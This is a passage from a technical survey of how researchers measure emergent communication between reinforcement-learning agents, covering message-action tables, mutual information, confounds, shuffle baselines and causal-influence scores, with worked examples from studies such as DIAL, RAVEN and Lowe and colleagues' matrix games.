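The sum runs over every cell of the table. p(m, a) is the share of all cases in the cell for message m and action a, p(m) is the share in that row, and p(a) is the share in that column. The action a is the sender's next action for speaker consistency and the other agent's next action for instantaneous coordination. The sum equals the mutual information defined earlier, H(a) − H(a | m). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses that form for the receiver's actions, in a method meant to make agents rely more on intact messages and less on damaged ones.

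Speaker consistency can be high because of how the agents were built. Mul and colleagues' Guide computed its own actions from its messages, so a close link between the two was almost guaranteed. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly trains messages to predict the sender's actions. A high score there confirms that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the agents discovered a use for announcing their plans.

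The Learner's table is more informative because the Learner also had its own view of the grid and could ignore the Guide. The Learner's actions were linked to the messages too, but the link weakened as it learned. In the table of observations, the Guide clearly preferred a different message for each of three target positions: straight ahead, left and right. When the target was out of sight, the Guide's messages were more varied.

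Lowe and colleagues describe another score for tables of observations, called context independence, which uses both row and column percentages. Each thing the sender might report, such as "target on the left", is matched with the message that most reliably indicates it. The score for "left" is the probability of "left" given that message, multiplied by the probability of that message given "left". Context independence is the average of these scores over everything the sender might report. If a sender uses two messages equally often for "left" and never for anything else, the score for "left" is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Mutual information would not penalise these synonyms, since either message identifies "left" perfectly.

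### Two tables of 1,000 episodes

The following two tables have similar diagonals but opposite implications. In the first, both messages and both actions are equally common.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 450 | 50 |
| Message 1 | 50 | 450 |

Every row and column has a share of 0.5, so each cell would hold 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the cases if messages and actions were unrelated. The diagonal cells actually hold 0.45 each and the others 0.05. The mutual information is

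2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

In the second table, message 0 and action 0 are both much more common.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 810 | 90 |
| Message 1 | 90 | 10 |

The messages in this table carry no information about the actions, although having 82% of the cases on the diagonal makes them look like a fairly good code. Action 0 follows 90% of the time whichever message comes first. If messages and actions were unrelated, the top left cell would hold 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the cases, which matches the observed share, and the other cells match in the same way. Every logarithm in the formula is therefore log 1 = 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. Always guessing action 0 would be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for guessing from the diagonal.

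Base rates also limit how high the score can go. Suppose action 1 is still rare but the code is perfect, with counts of 900 and 100 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The mutual information is only 0.47 bits, because an action that is nearly always the same leaves little uncertainty to remove. The first table scores higher despite its 100 mistakes. Dividing by the entropy of the actions corrects for this, giving the perfect code 100% and the first table 53%. A study that compares codes across tasks should therefore report both the mutual information and this percentage.

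### How small samples imitate a code

Even messages with no connection to the actions will not fill a table in perfect proportion, and mutual information counts every departure as a relationship. It can't be negative, so these errors don't cancel out. For unrelated messages and actions, the average inflation is roughly

(M − 1)(A − 1) / (2N) nats

where M is the number of messages, A is the number of actions and N is the number of independent cases. With 16 messages, ten actions and 100 episodes this comes to about 1 bit, so random messages would seem to carry as much information as a perfect one-bit code. With 10,000 episodes it is 0.01 bits.

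Large vocabularies make this problem worse. When Unger and Bruni's sender spoke at every step, it used 495 different messages, and the three most common made up only 29% of the total. Each of those three led to the same action every time. But a message that occurs only once also has 100% of its cases in one cell, so a row's percentages are hard to interpret without its count.

Lowe and colleagues measured the chance level by replacing the sender's messages with random ones. They used three game sizes and ran 1,000 test games for each of ten training runs. The scores below are speaker consistency in nats.

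| Messages × actions | Learned messages | Random messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 | 0.187 | 0.001 |
| 6 × 4 | 0.476 | 0.008 |
| 10 × 8 | 0.541 | 0.016 |

The chance level rises with the size of the table, but the learned messages score far above it in every game, so sampling error can't explain their scores. The formula predicts 0.0015, 0.0075 and 0.032 for the random messages. The prediction for the largest game is about twice the measured value, possibly because the agents rarely used some of their eight actions.

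Researchers can find a table's chance level by keeping the actions in place, reassigning the messages to episodes at random, recalculating the score, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling preserves how common each message and action is but breaks any link between them. If episodes have many steps, each episode's messages should move together as a sequence, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as separate evidence.

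For example, a table with counts of 7 and 3 in one row and 3 and 7 in the other has a mutual information of 0.12 bits. Shuffling would produce a table at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so those 20 episodes are weak evidence of a code. The same proportions in 1,000 episodes would almost never occur by chance.

More episodes from one team do not show what other teams would learn. In Lowe and colleagues' smallest game, the standard error over ten runs was 0.032, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.1 nats, a large spread for an average of 0.187. A study should therefore score each training run separately and report an interval over the runs. It should not add up the counts from different runs, because a team with the code in the first table above and a team with the opposite code would together give 500 in every cell, which would hide both codes.

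### A navigator with a helper who has the map

*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) includes a table for a more realistic task, in which a navigator moves through 3D scans of buildings to find coloured cylinders in a set order. The navigator has a camera and knows which colour comes next. A second agent, the oracle, has a map that shows the cylinders and the navigator's position, but not which cylinder is the current goal. The agents exchange two rounds of messages before each of the navigator's moves.

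Patel and colleagues tested messages made of two unrestricted real numbers, which they describe as the continuous communication of DIAL, and messages made of two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, that add up to 1. Their action table covers only the probability messages, which they sorted into three groups by p₁ for the analysis. The navigator received the exact values. The percentages are for the navigator's next action after the oracle's second message, and "found" means that it declared the goal reached.

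| p₁ | Usual position of the goal | Found | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | behind, out of view | 0.8% | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | close, in front | 0.3% | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% |
| above 0.8 | further ahead | 0.0% | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% |

Patel and colleagues point out that the navigator moves forward most often when the goal is far ahead and never declares the goal found in that case, as one would expect. It is harder to explain why the navigator declares the goal found more often when the goal is usually behind it than when the goal is close in front. The table gives no counts, so those two small percentages may be based on few cases.

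The link between message and action is also weaker than the table suggests. Moving forward is the most common action in every row, so knowing the message would never change an observer's best guess about the next action. The mutual information is at most about 0.03 bits, however often each kind of message occurred, while the uncertainty about the next action is about 1.5 bits.

Yet communication clearly helped. With one goal to find, the navigator succeeded 56% of the time without messages and 85% with them. With three goals, it found 26% of the goals without messages and 70% with messages. The messages also closely reflected the oracle's map. A classifier could predict the message group from the goal's position with 89% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The score is probably small because each action is only a step of 25 centimetres or a turn of 30 degrees. Walls and furniture therefore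 often determine the next move, and a small bias in the right direction adds up over a long walk.

Patel and colleagues found that random messages did not hurt the navigator's performance while the goal was in view, so it was relying on its camera then. A goal further ahead is often in view, so the camera, rather than the messages, may account for part of the 63.4%.

For the DIAL-style messages, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the original values instead of grouping the numbers. One classifier used the navigator's first message to identify which of eight colours the navigator was looking for, and was right 69.7% of the time. Another used the oracle's reply to identify which of four ranges of direction contained the goal, and was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Like a table of observations, these results measure what the messages contain. The researchers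 did not publish a matching table of actions.

### Traffic lights and pointwise mutual information

Gupta and colleagues' traffic lights exchanged short strings of bits with neighbouring junctions, and gradients passed between them much as in DIAL. To find out whether certain messages went with certain signals, the researchers built a matrix for each pair of junctions, with one junction's actions as rows and the other's messages as columns. Each cell held the pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm from the formula above without its weight:

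log [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ]

A positive value means that the message and the action occur together more often than they would by chance, and a negative value means that they do so less often. In the first table of 1,000 episodes, the diagonal cells have a value of 0.85 bits and the others have a value of −2.32 bits. The average over all 1,000 episodes is the mutual information, 0.53 bits.

This measure shows which message goes with which action, but it exaggerates the link when a message is rare. If a message occurs once, just before an action that makes up 10% of all actions, the cell gets log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. This single coincidence scores almost four times as high as the reliable pairings in the first table.

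With many possible messages, the matrices were too large to read directly. Gupta and colleagues reduced each message to two numbers with singular value decomposition, which keeps the strongest patterns in a matrix. They then plotted the messages, colouring each by the action it was most strongly linked to. The colours formed separate clusters, and they concluded that neighbouring junctions used particular sets of messages for particular actions.

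The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the positions and the colours come from the same matrix. Messages with similar links to actions will be close together and tend to have the same colour, even if the links are accidental. A plot of shuffled messages would show how much grouping to expect by chance, but Gupta and colleagues do not report one.

Their performance tests are stronger evidence that the messages were useful. They trained a team in which one junction chose its signals without using its own view of the traffic, and the average reward was −75, compared with −65 for the normal team. When a neighbouring junction also couldn't use its own view, the reward fell to −170. The first junction had apparently been getting much of the information it needed from its neighbours.

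### What a well-made table establishes

A table of messages against actions shows that the two are statistically related if its timing is correct, its counts are published and its score is well above the shuffled level in most training runs. It also shows how strong the relationship is and which pairings produce it. If the table compares messages with the sender's own actions or observations, such a relationship meets Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive signalling, which requires only that messages depend statistically on one or the other.

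Messages can be related to the receiver's actions for other reasons, such as the rules of the game. In some of Contractor and colleagues' network defence games, for example, receiving a message made the "analyse" action available, so messages and analysis would be related even if the sender had sent them at random times. A researcher should leave out the cases where the rules make an action impossible, or at least mark them.

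Dividing a table by what the receiver sees can reveal a much clearer rule. Unger and Bruni's receiver could see only its own cell and the one in front of it. In the version with one message per episode, the receiver moved forward 78% of the time and turned left 22% of the time after the most common message. Separating the cases by what was in front of the receiver showed that it always moved forward if the cell was empty and always turned left at a wall. The message had started a search around the edge of the room. The split did not fully explain another common message, which still led to a mixture of actions when the way was clear.

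A good table also allows predictions about new episodes. Mul and colleagues used theirs to choose messages linked to particular actions, then took over the Guide's channel and sent 500 of them to the Learner at random moments. The Learner took the predicted action 76% of the time in a simple room and 72% in a room with distracting objects.

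## When does a message-action table mislead?

A table of messages against actions can show a strong relationship even when the receiver ignores every message. It can also show no relationship when the receiver depends on the messages completely. Both errors can occur even with thousands of episodes.

### Messages that nobody reads

Lowe and colleagues produced a clear false positive with simple two-player games. In each round, both agents see two payoff tables, which list what each agent earns for every combination of actions. One agent, chosen at random, sends a message. The other reads it and replies, and then both act at the same time. The agents' interests only partly overlap.

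When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. Most settled on a single action, which left no uncertainty for a message to reduce. The researchers then drew new payoffs for every round to make each agent less sure what the other would do. With this change, the messages predicted the sender's next action far better than random messages would. The obvious explanation is that the agents were announcing their plans to coordinate.

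To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents on a scrambled channel. Each agent still produced a message, but throughout training the other agent received a random one instead. The messages could not affect anyone's behaviour, yet they predicted the sender's actions just as well. The table gives speaker consistency in nats for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

| How the agents trained | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 | Average reward, 2 × 2 |
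|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| With scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| With the message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| With a separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

In the smallest games, the difference between normal and scrambled training is a tenth of the standard error. The rewards are also nearly equal, so a working channel barely increased what these agents earned. Even in the normally trained pairs, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action probabilities in 89% of the 2 × 2 games and 99.9% of the 8 × 8 games.

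Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict an agent's action, with and without that agent's message. Leaving out the message barely reduced their accuracy, because they could already predict the likely action from the payoffs, which both agents could see. The receivers therefore had little reason to use the messages.

### How an untrained output can look like a signal

The correlation came mostly from the design of the agents' networks. Each agent had two hidden layers, followed by one linear output for actions and another for messages. To choose actions well, an agent needed hidden layers that separated games calling for different actions. The message output took the same last hidden layer as input as the action output did, so the messages tended to reflect that separation even when the message output's weights were random.

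Suppose one hidden value, h, is 1 before action 1 and −1 before action 0, and the two actions are equally common. If an untrained message output happens to give h a weight of 1, the agent sends message 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is 73% before action 1 and 27% before action 0. The mutual information between message and action is then 0.16 bits, even though the message output has had no training.

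Lowe and colleagues checked this explanation by plotting the last hidden layer for 100 random games. The games grouped by the agent's next action in the shared network but not in a separate message network.

The researchers say that separate networks made the correlation disappear completely. That fits the 8 × 8 games, where the score was 0.020, close to the 0.016 for random messages. But in the 4 × 4 games the score was 0.124, about a quarter of the normal value and well above the 0.008 for random messages. This is probably because both networks still see the same payoffs, so their outputs can be related even without shared layers.

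The result also held when Lowe and colleagues gave agents a memory of the last five rounds and trained them with a different algorithm. In the 2 × 2 games, speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

### Does DIAL have the same problem?

The original DIAL network, designed by Foerster and colleagues, could produce the same false positive because it computes the action values and the message from the same final hidden layer. It also takes the agent's previous action as an input, so a message can reflect that action too.

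DIAL, however, adjusts messages using the gradient of the receiver's error, whereas Lowe and colleagues' agents adjusted theirs according to a reward that hardly depended on the messages. If the receiver responds to a message, the gradient makes that message more useful to the receiver, and the accidental correlation may shrink.

If the receiver ignores the message, the sender's message output gets no gradient, so its weights stay fixed while training on actions keeps changing the layers below. This is almost the same as leaving the message output untrained, which preserved 85% of the normal speaker consistency in the 2 × 2 games. A table of a DIAL sender's messages against its own actions is therefore least reliable when the receiver ignores the messages, which is the case a researcher most needs to detect.

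Lowe and colleagues did not test DIAL, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The task also matters. In DIAL's digit games, a receiver cannot see the information it needs, so a team that does much better than chance must be using its messages. The same inference does not hold in the matrix games, because the receiver could see everything relevant.

Some later versions of DIAL, such as the two-network design and the traffic-light version by Vanneste and colleagues, share no layers between actions and messages. This removes one source of accidental correlation, but both networks may still react to the same observation. If a traffic-light agent reports a long queue and gives that queue a green light, its messages will predict its actions whether or not a neighbour reads them.

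### Two robots watching the same lamp

A message-action table can mislead because the receiver's actions can match the messages even when the receiver ignores them. Suppose two robots see the same lamp, which is red half the time and green otherwise. The sender sends 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green, and the receiver brakes when it sees red. The table shows a perfect match between message and action, with a mutual information of 1 bit. Yet the receiver would do the same if someone cut the channel, because the lamp causes both the message and the action.

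Splitting the cases by the colour of the lamp gives 0 bits in each half, because the message never varies while the lamp stays the same. But this would also happen if the receiver couldn't see the lamp and relied entirely on the message. The records of what the robots sent and did therefore can't show whether the receiver used the lamp or the message.

Mistakes by the sender make it possible to tell them apart. Suppose it sends the wrong message 10% of the time.

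| Lamp | Message | Cases | Stops by a receiver that follows the lamp | Stops by a receiver that follows the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| red | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| green | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| green | 0 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

If the receiver follows the lamp, the pooled table still shows 0.53 bits of mutual information, the same as the fairly good code in the previous section. Splitting the table by the lamp reduces this to 0. If the receiver follows the message, the pooled table shows 1 bit and the split tables show 0.47.

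The split figure is the conditional mutual information, I(m; a | z). It is the average of the mutual information between message m and action a within each context z, weighted by how often each context occurs. Here z is the colour of the lamp.

Researchers can also split the data by message and check whether the original fact still predicts the receiver's choice. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) applies this test to a game in which the receiver has to pick the object that the sender was shown. In every experiment, once the message was known, the object gave almost no further information about the receiver's choice, as we would expect if the receiver learned about the object only from the message. The test is less informative when each message identifies one object exactly, because the object then adds no information beyond the message,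 whatever the receiver uses.

A researcher can split the table only by contexts that someone recorded. In repeated games, both agents may remember the same earlier rounds, and that history can influence both messages and actions. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language models that exchange numbers, therefore treats a relationship between messages and actions in repeated games as consistent with a receiver that responds to messages, but not as proof of one. The study tests for coincidence by pairing message sequences with the wrong action sequences. This breaks any link through shared history as well as any link through the channel, so a significant result doesn't show which link was responsible.

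Shared weights could combine the two kinds of false positive in a DIAL team. Agents with the same weights are likely to choose similar actions when they see similar things, so if a message accidentally reveals the sender's action through the shared layers, it will also predict the receiver's action.

### A perfect code with a flat table

Suppose the sender reports whether a goal is to the north or the south. The receiver knows whether it is facing east or west, and must turn left or right towards the goal. It follows every message correctly.

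| Receiver faces | Message | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | north | 250 | 0 |
| east | south | 0 | 250 |
| west | north | 0 | 250 |
| west | south | 250 | 0 |

Pooling the two directions the receiver can face gives 250 cases in every cell, because each message leads to a left turn half the time. The mutual information between message and action is then 0 bits. Splitting the table by direction gives 1 bit in each half, the most that two actions allow.

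If 0 stands for north, east and left, and 1 stands for south, west and right, then the action is the message XOR the context. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

The cancellation is complete only when the contexts are equally common. If the receiver faces east 70% of the time, the pooled table has 0.12 bits of mutual information, and the code looks weak and unreliable even if the receiver follows every message perfectly.

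The interaction information is the pooled figure minus the split figure, though some authors reverse the sign. It is −1 bit in the compass example and +1 bit for the robots whose sender always reports the lamp correctly. A negative value means the pooled table understates how closely message and action are related within each context. A positive value means the context accounts for some of the pooled relationship.

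Two of the games Foerster and colleagues analysed have this XOR structure. In the small game used earlier to explain the gradient, the receiver should choose s1 XOR s2, where s1 is the digit the sender sees and s2 is the digit the receiver sees. Even if the sender reports s1 perfectly, the table of messages against the receiver's actions is flat.

The same is true of colour-digit MNIST, where the best protocol is to send the parity of one's digit. The receiver must combine that parity with its own colour to choose an action. If colours and parities are equally common, a team using this protocol scores 0 bits for instantaneous coordination. It also scores 0 for speaker consistency, because a sender's action depends on its own colour and its partner's digit, while its message depends on its own digit. A table of messages against the sender's digits would show the code, as would a table of the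 receiver's actions split by the receiver's colour.

Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to criticise instantaneous coordination. One agent always announces its next action truthfully. The other looks at the payoffs, which change every round, and picks the best response. With two actions and independent payoffs, the best response copies the announcement in a quarter of the games, reverses it in a quarter and does not depend on it in the other half. If both announcements are equally likely whatever the payoffs, the mutual information between announcement and response is 0 bits when pooled across games and 0.5 bits when conditioned on the payoffs.

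Splitting can be difficult when payoffs are continuous, as in this example. The same payoff table never occurs twice, so the researcher has to decide which contexts are similar enough to group. Finer groups also leave fewer cases in each table, which raises the chance score. With four messages, four actions and 1,000 cases, the formula from the previous section gives a chance score of 0.006 bits for one pooled table, but about 0.32 bits when the cases are split into 50 contexts. To measure the chance level after a split, a researcher should shuffle messages only within each context.

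### RAVEN and the cost of averaging

The same cancellation can also lead to poorly designed messages. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a sender that has only four symbols and must decide which situations can share one. A natural rule is to give two situations the same symbol if each of the receiver's actions has the same value in both.

Suppose a correct turn in the compass example is worth 1 and a wrong turn −1. When the goal is to the north, turning left is worth 1 if the receiver faces east and −1 if it faces west, so it averages 0. Turning right also averages 0. Both averages are the same when the goal is to the south, so a designer who compares them would give north and south the same symbol, and the message would be useless.

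RAVEN compares the action values within each receiver context instead. Its main version works as follows:

1. A teacher network that sees every agent's observations learns the value of each action.
2. The method subtracts the average over actions, because only the differences between actions affect the receiver's choice.
3. It sorts the sender's observations into 12 types and the receiver's into 12 contexts. Features that strongly affect the differences between actions count for more in sorting the contexts.
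4. It checks all 611,501 ways to divide the 12 types into four groups and keeps the one that best preserves those differences within each context.
5. A sender network learns to send the symbol for each group. The trainer then freezes it, and the receivers learn to combine the symbols with their own full observations.

The sender never needs to know the receiver's context, and one symbol can mean "go left" in one context and "go right" in another.

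Sun and colleagues measured how much the contexts mattered in a task where two agents each knew only the other's goal. The average return over ten training runs was −19.27 without messages and −9.45 with RAVEN. When the method averaged the values over all contexts before choosing the groups, the return was −17.63, a loss of 83% of the benefit of communication. Basing the contexts on everything the receiver could see was nearly as bad, at −16.99. A researcher who splits a message-action table faces a similar choice and should favour the features that affect the receiver's decision.

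RAVEN had a higher return than all five other communication methods in seven of eight navigation settings. The exception was a ring of six agents, where messages seemed to matter little, since removing them at test time lowered RAVEN's return by only 0.41. A version of RAVEN that doesn't need a teacher caught the prey in 96.0% of predator-prey games, compared with 53.2% for the same learning method without messages.

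Sun and colleagues point out that this cancellation does not affect DIAL's training. DIAL computes the receiver's error from the receiver's own observation before passing the gradient back, so every round of the small game pushed the message in the right direction. DIAL can therefore learn a context-dependent code that a pooled table would miss.

Sun and colleagues argue that biased gradients through a discrete channel limit methods like DIAL. A learned four-symbol channel with the same teacher reached −14.49, about half of RAVEN's improvement, which fits that argument. But they did not test DIAL. DIAL's original DRU gives an exact gradient for the noisy channel it uses in training. The mismatch comes later, when the threshold replaces that channel.

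Overall scores can also hide opposing effects, making a model seem to ignore messages that do affect it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied language models that passed each other internal numerical states instead of text. On school mathematics problems, messages lowered a small model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. Messages from the wrong problems lowered it by 6.17 points. The right content therefore improved accuracy by 5.17 points, slightly less than the harm from receiving a message at all. *Draft-KV* (2026) also compares correct, mismatched and missing messages.

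### Effects that come later

Even a separate table for every delay can miss an effect whose timing varies. Suppose a sender tells a robot whether to turn left or right at the next junction, which is equally likely to be anywhere from one to ten steps away. The robot drives straight at all other steps. A table for any single delay includes the turn in only a tenth of the cases, so it shows just 0.1 bits of mutual information between message and action, even though the robot obeys every message. Pairing each message with the robot's next turn, however long that takes, gives 1 bit.

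In multi-step MNIST, only the guess at the fifth step earns a reward. A table that pairs the first bit with the receiver's action at the second step could show no relationship even if the receiver remembers that bit and uses it for the fifth-step guess. Speaker consistency can also miss messages because, as Lowe and colleagues note, a message may describe something the sender saw or did earlier, which need not predict its next action.

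Timing errors can affect training as well as analysis. Sun and colleagues compared RAVEN with several methods, including MACC, which uses a central network to estimate how useful each message is. MACC's average return in the two-agent task was −48.12, far worse than sending no messages. The researchers attribute this to the one-step delay in their channel, because MACC gave each message credit for actions taken before any agent had received it.

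### Synonyms and codes spread over several symbols

If a sender uses several messages for the same thing, their counts are spread over several rows. This makes the code harder to distinguish from chance, though it doesn't reduce the true mutual information. Suppose a sender has 50 messages for "left" and 50 for "right", and the receiver always takes the matching action. If each message appears twice, the table gives 1 bit of mutual information, while unrelated messages and actions would give about 0.5 bits by chance. If each message appears only once, both would give 1 bit. A researcher can merge messages that lead to similar actions, but should choose the groups on one half of the data and test them on the other.

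The meaning of a message can also depend on who sends it. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that had to choose the best tool for a fruit. The agents used different codes for the same meanings, depending on which agent described the fruit and which described the tools. Pooling these codes in one table can cancel them out, as can pooling the receiver's contexts. DIAL agents that share weights could also use different codes, because each agent receives its own index as an input.

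A table built from one bit at a time can also fail to show a code that depends on the combination of bits. Suppose the two actions are equally common, and a sender transmits 00 or 11 with equal probability for action 0, and 01 or 10 with equal probability for action 1. Each bit alone then has 0 bits of mutual information with the receiver's action, but the two bits together have 1 bit.

The symbols in a longer message can form a hierarchy. In one code that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first symbol stood for food and the second for baked food. When a later symbol's meaning depends on the earlier ones, a separate table for that symbol may mix several meanings.

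Counting whole messages solves this problem but needs much more data. With four bits, ten actions and 1,000 independent cases, the chance score is about 0.1 bits. With ten bits, the same formula gives 6.6 bits, twice the maximum possible with ten actions, so the table would be useless. One alternative is to train a classifier to predict the action from the whole message and test it on new episodes.

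Agents may communicate without using the content of their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni report cases where agents conveyed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game. A table of symbols would not show this, so the researcher should also compare actions with the number and timing of messages.

### Table patterns and their rival explanations

| Pattern | Possible explanations |
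|---|---|
| Messages predict the sender's own action | The sender is announcing its plan; the action and message outputs share layers; both respond to the same observation |
| Messages predict the receiver's action | The receiver follows the messages; both agents see the same thing or remember the same history; the rules of the game link messages to actions |
| A strong relationship disappears when split by context | The context drives both the message and the action; the message never varies within a context, so the split can't show whether the receiver uses it |
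| The pooled table is weak | The code is unreliable; a reliable code changes with the receiver's context; the effects occur after varying delays |
| The pooled table is flat | The receiver ignores the messages; opposite meanings cancel between contexts or senders; the table uses the wrong delay; the code depends on several symbols together, or on the number or timing of messages |
| Many messages occur once or twice, each always with the same action | The sender uses synonyms; the sample is too small to rule out coincidence |

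## Which tests show that a message changes what the receiver does?

A researcher can test whether a message affects a receiver by running the same receiver twice from the same point and changing only the message. If the action probabilities differ, the message caused the difference. This test can resolve cases that a log can't. In the example of two robots watching a lamp, the researcher shows the receiver a red lamp but sends it the message for green. The receiver brakes if it follows the lamp and drives on if it follows the message.

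A researcher can easily change one message to a trained network and hold everything else fixed, because they can save and restore everything the network uses. For a DIAL receiver, that means its observation, memory, previous action, index and any messages from other agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the memory has to stay fixed along with the current view. Otherwise, an earlier event in the game could explain the change in action.

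### Measuring influence on the next action

Lowe and colleagues turned this comparison into a score, the causal influence of communication (CIC). The one-step version works as follows:

1. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation.
2. For every possible message m, find the probability p(m) that the sender would send it and the receiver's action probabilities p(a | m) after getting it.
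3. Multiply the two to get p(a, m), and add these up over all messages to get p(a), the receiver's average action probabilities in this game.
4. Compute Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ] over all messages and actions.
5. Repeat for many games and average the results.

The formula is the same as for instantaneous coordination, but the probabilities come from one situation at a time. Opposite meanings in different contexts therefore can't cancel out the way they did in the compass example.

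Suppose a robot is equally likely to receive a 1 or a 0. At a junction it usually brakes after a 1, and on an open road it ignores its messages.

| Situation | Brakes after 1 | Brakes after 0 | Average | Influence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Open road | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The figure for the junction is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If half the test games take place at junctions, the CIC is 0.18 nats. A study should also report how the CIC varies between games, since the same average could come from a weak influence in every game.

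The weights p(m) cause a problem for DIAL. If the sender sends a 1 with probability 0.99 at this junction, the score there drops from 0.37 to 0.017 nats, although the receiver reacts to each message as before. If the sender always sends the same message there, the score is 0. A deployed DIAL sender is deterministic, because the threshold turns its output into a single bit, so the algorithm as printed would measure no influence even in a perfect DIAL team. Giving every message equal weight fixes this, but the score then includes reactions to messages that the sender would never send in that situation.

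With exploration off, a DIAL receiver always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If a message raises one action's Q-value from 0.2 to 0.6 while another action's is 0.7, the receiver's behaviour doesn't change and the message adds nothing to the causal influence of communication (CIC).

### A minimum that should be zero

Lowe and colleagues applied CIC to their normally trained agents, whose messages in the matrix games predicted the sender's own actions. The excess in this table is the average minus the stated minimum. All scores are in nats.

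| Game | Stated minimum | Average | Excess | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The minimum CIC should be zero, as it is for any mutual information. The stated minimums are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of possible messages in each game. A calculation that weighted all messages equally but divided by p(m) one time too many would add exactly these amounts. If that is what happened, the true CIC is the reported value minus the stated minimum.

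On that reading, the average influence was tiny, but the 2% criterion is lenient. In the 2 × 2 games it allows an excess of 0.028 nats, so messages that shifted the receiver's chance of picking an action between 39% and 61% would still count as having almost no effect. If the 89.3% of games near the minimum had no excess, the rest would average about 0.2 nats, which is a clear influence. In the smallest games, the message could therefore have mattered in a minority of cases.

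### A conversation about fruit and tools

In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) applied a similar measure to a two-way conversation. One agent gets a fruit and the other gets two tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both receive a reward of 1 if it is the better tool for that fruit.

Their score, called message effect, is

KL( p(z | m) ‖ p̃(z) )

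where z is the receiver's next choice together with its reply, and p̃(z) is the average of its behaviour over randomly chosen messages. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [ p(z | m) / p̃(z) ] over what the receiver does after m. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Because the replacement messages are random, a sender that is certain of its message doesn't force the score to zero.

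The researchers estimated the score at each turn from ten samples of the receiver's behaviour and ten random messages. They counted a game as two-way communication if each agent sent at least one message with an effect above 0.1. These are the results for agents with memory and familiar kinds of fruit:

| | No channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better tool | 88.5% | 97.4% |
| Effect of the fruit agent on the tool agent | 0.11 | 3.0 |
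| Effect of the tool agent on the fruit agent | 0.064 | 1.8 |
| Games with two-way communication | 3.8% | 78% |

The fruit agent had more influence, probably because the tool agent made the final choice in 81% of games and needed information about the fruit.

The agents without a channel show that the test can produce false positives. They received only one fixed symbol in training, yet the fruit agent's average effect was 0.11, slightly above the threshold. The test gave these agents symbols they had not received in training and counted their untrained reactions as influence. Requiring an effect in both directions excluded most of these false positives.

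The larger scores are harder to interpret. For agents without memory, the fruit agent's effect averaged 5.0. If the random messages always included the one sent, the score could not exceed ln 10 = 2.3. The average is above that limit, so the random messages must sometimes have left out the one sent. When that happens, the score has no upper limit, and a few extreme turns can dominate the average.

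### Removing, replacing and choosing messages

Many studies use simpler tests that compare the team's performance with and without its normal messages. The results depend heavily on what replaces the messages. Suppose a switch is up 10% of the time. The sender sees the switch and sends 1 for up and 0 for down, and the receiver uses the bit to name the position.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
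| Normal messages | 100% |
| New team trained without a channel | 90% |
| Every message replaced with 0 | 90% |
| Random bits, half of them 1 | 50% |
| Messages swapped between episodes | 82% |
| Every message reversed | 0% |

The receiver relies completely on the message in every test of the original team, but the apparent loss ranges from 10 to 100 percentage points.

Training a new team without a channel measures how much the channel adds to the reward. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained agents to send compressed descriptions of what they saw. In one task, two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one. The average reward was 0.12 without a channel and 0.98 with one. But a single agent can open both doors by itself, so the low score without a channel partly reflects poor learning. The evidence is clearer in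 another task, where each agent had to name the picture its partner saw. Only the messages could reveal the picture, and the average reward rose from 0.08 without a channel to 0.35 with one.

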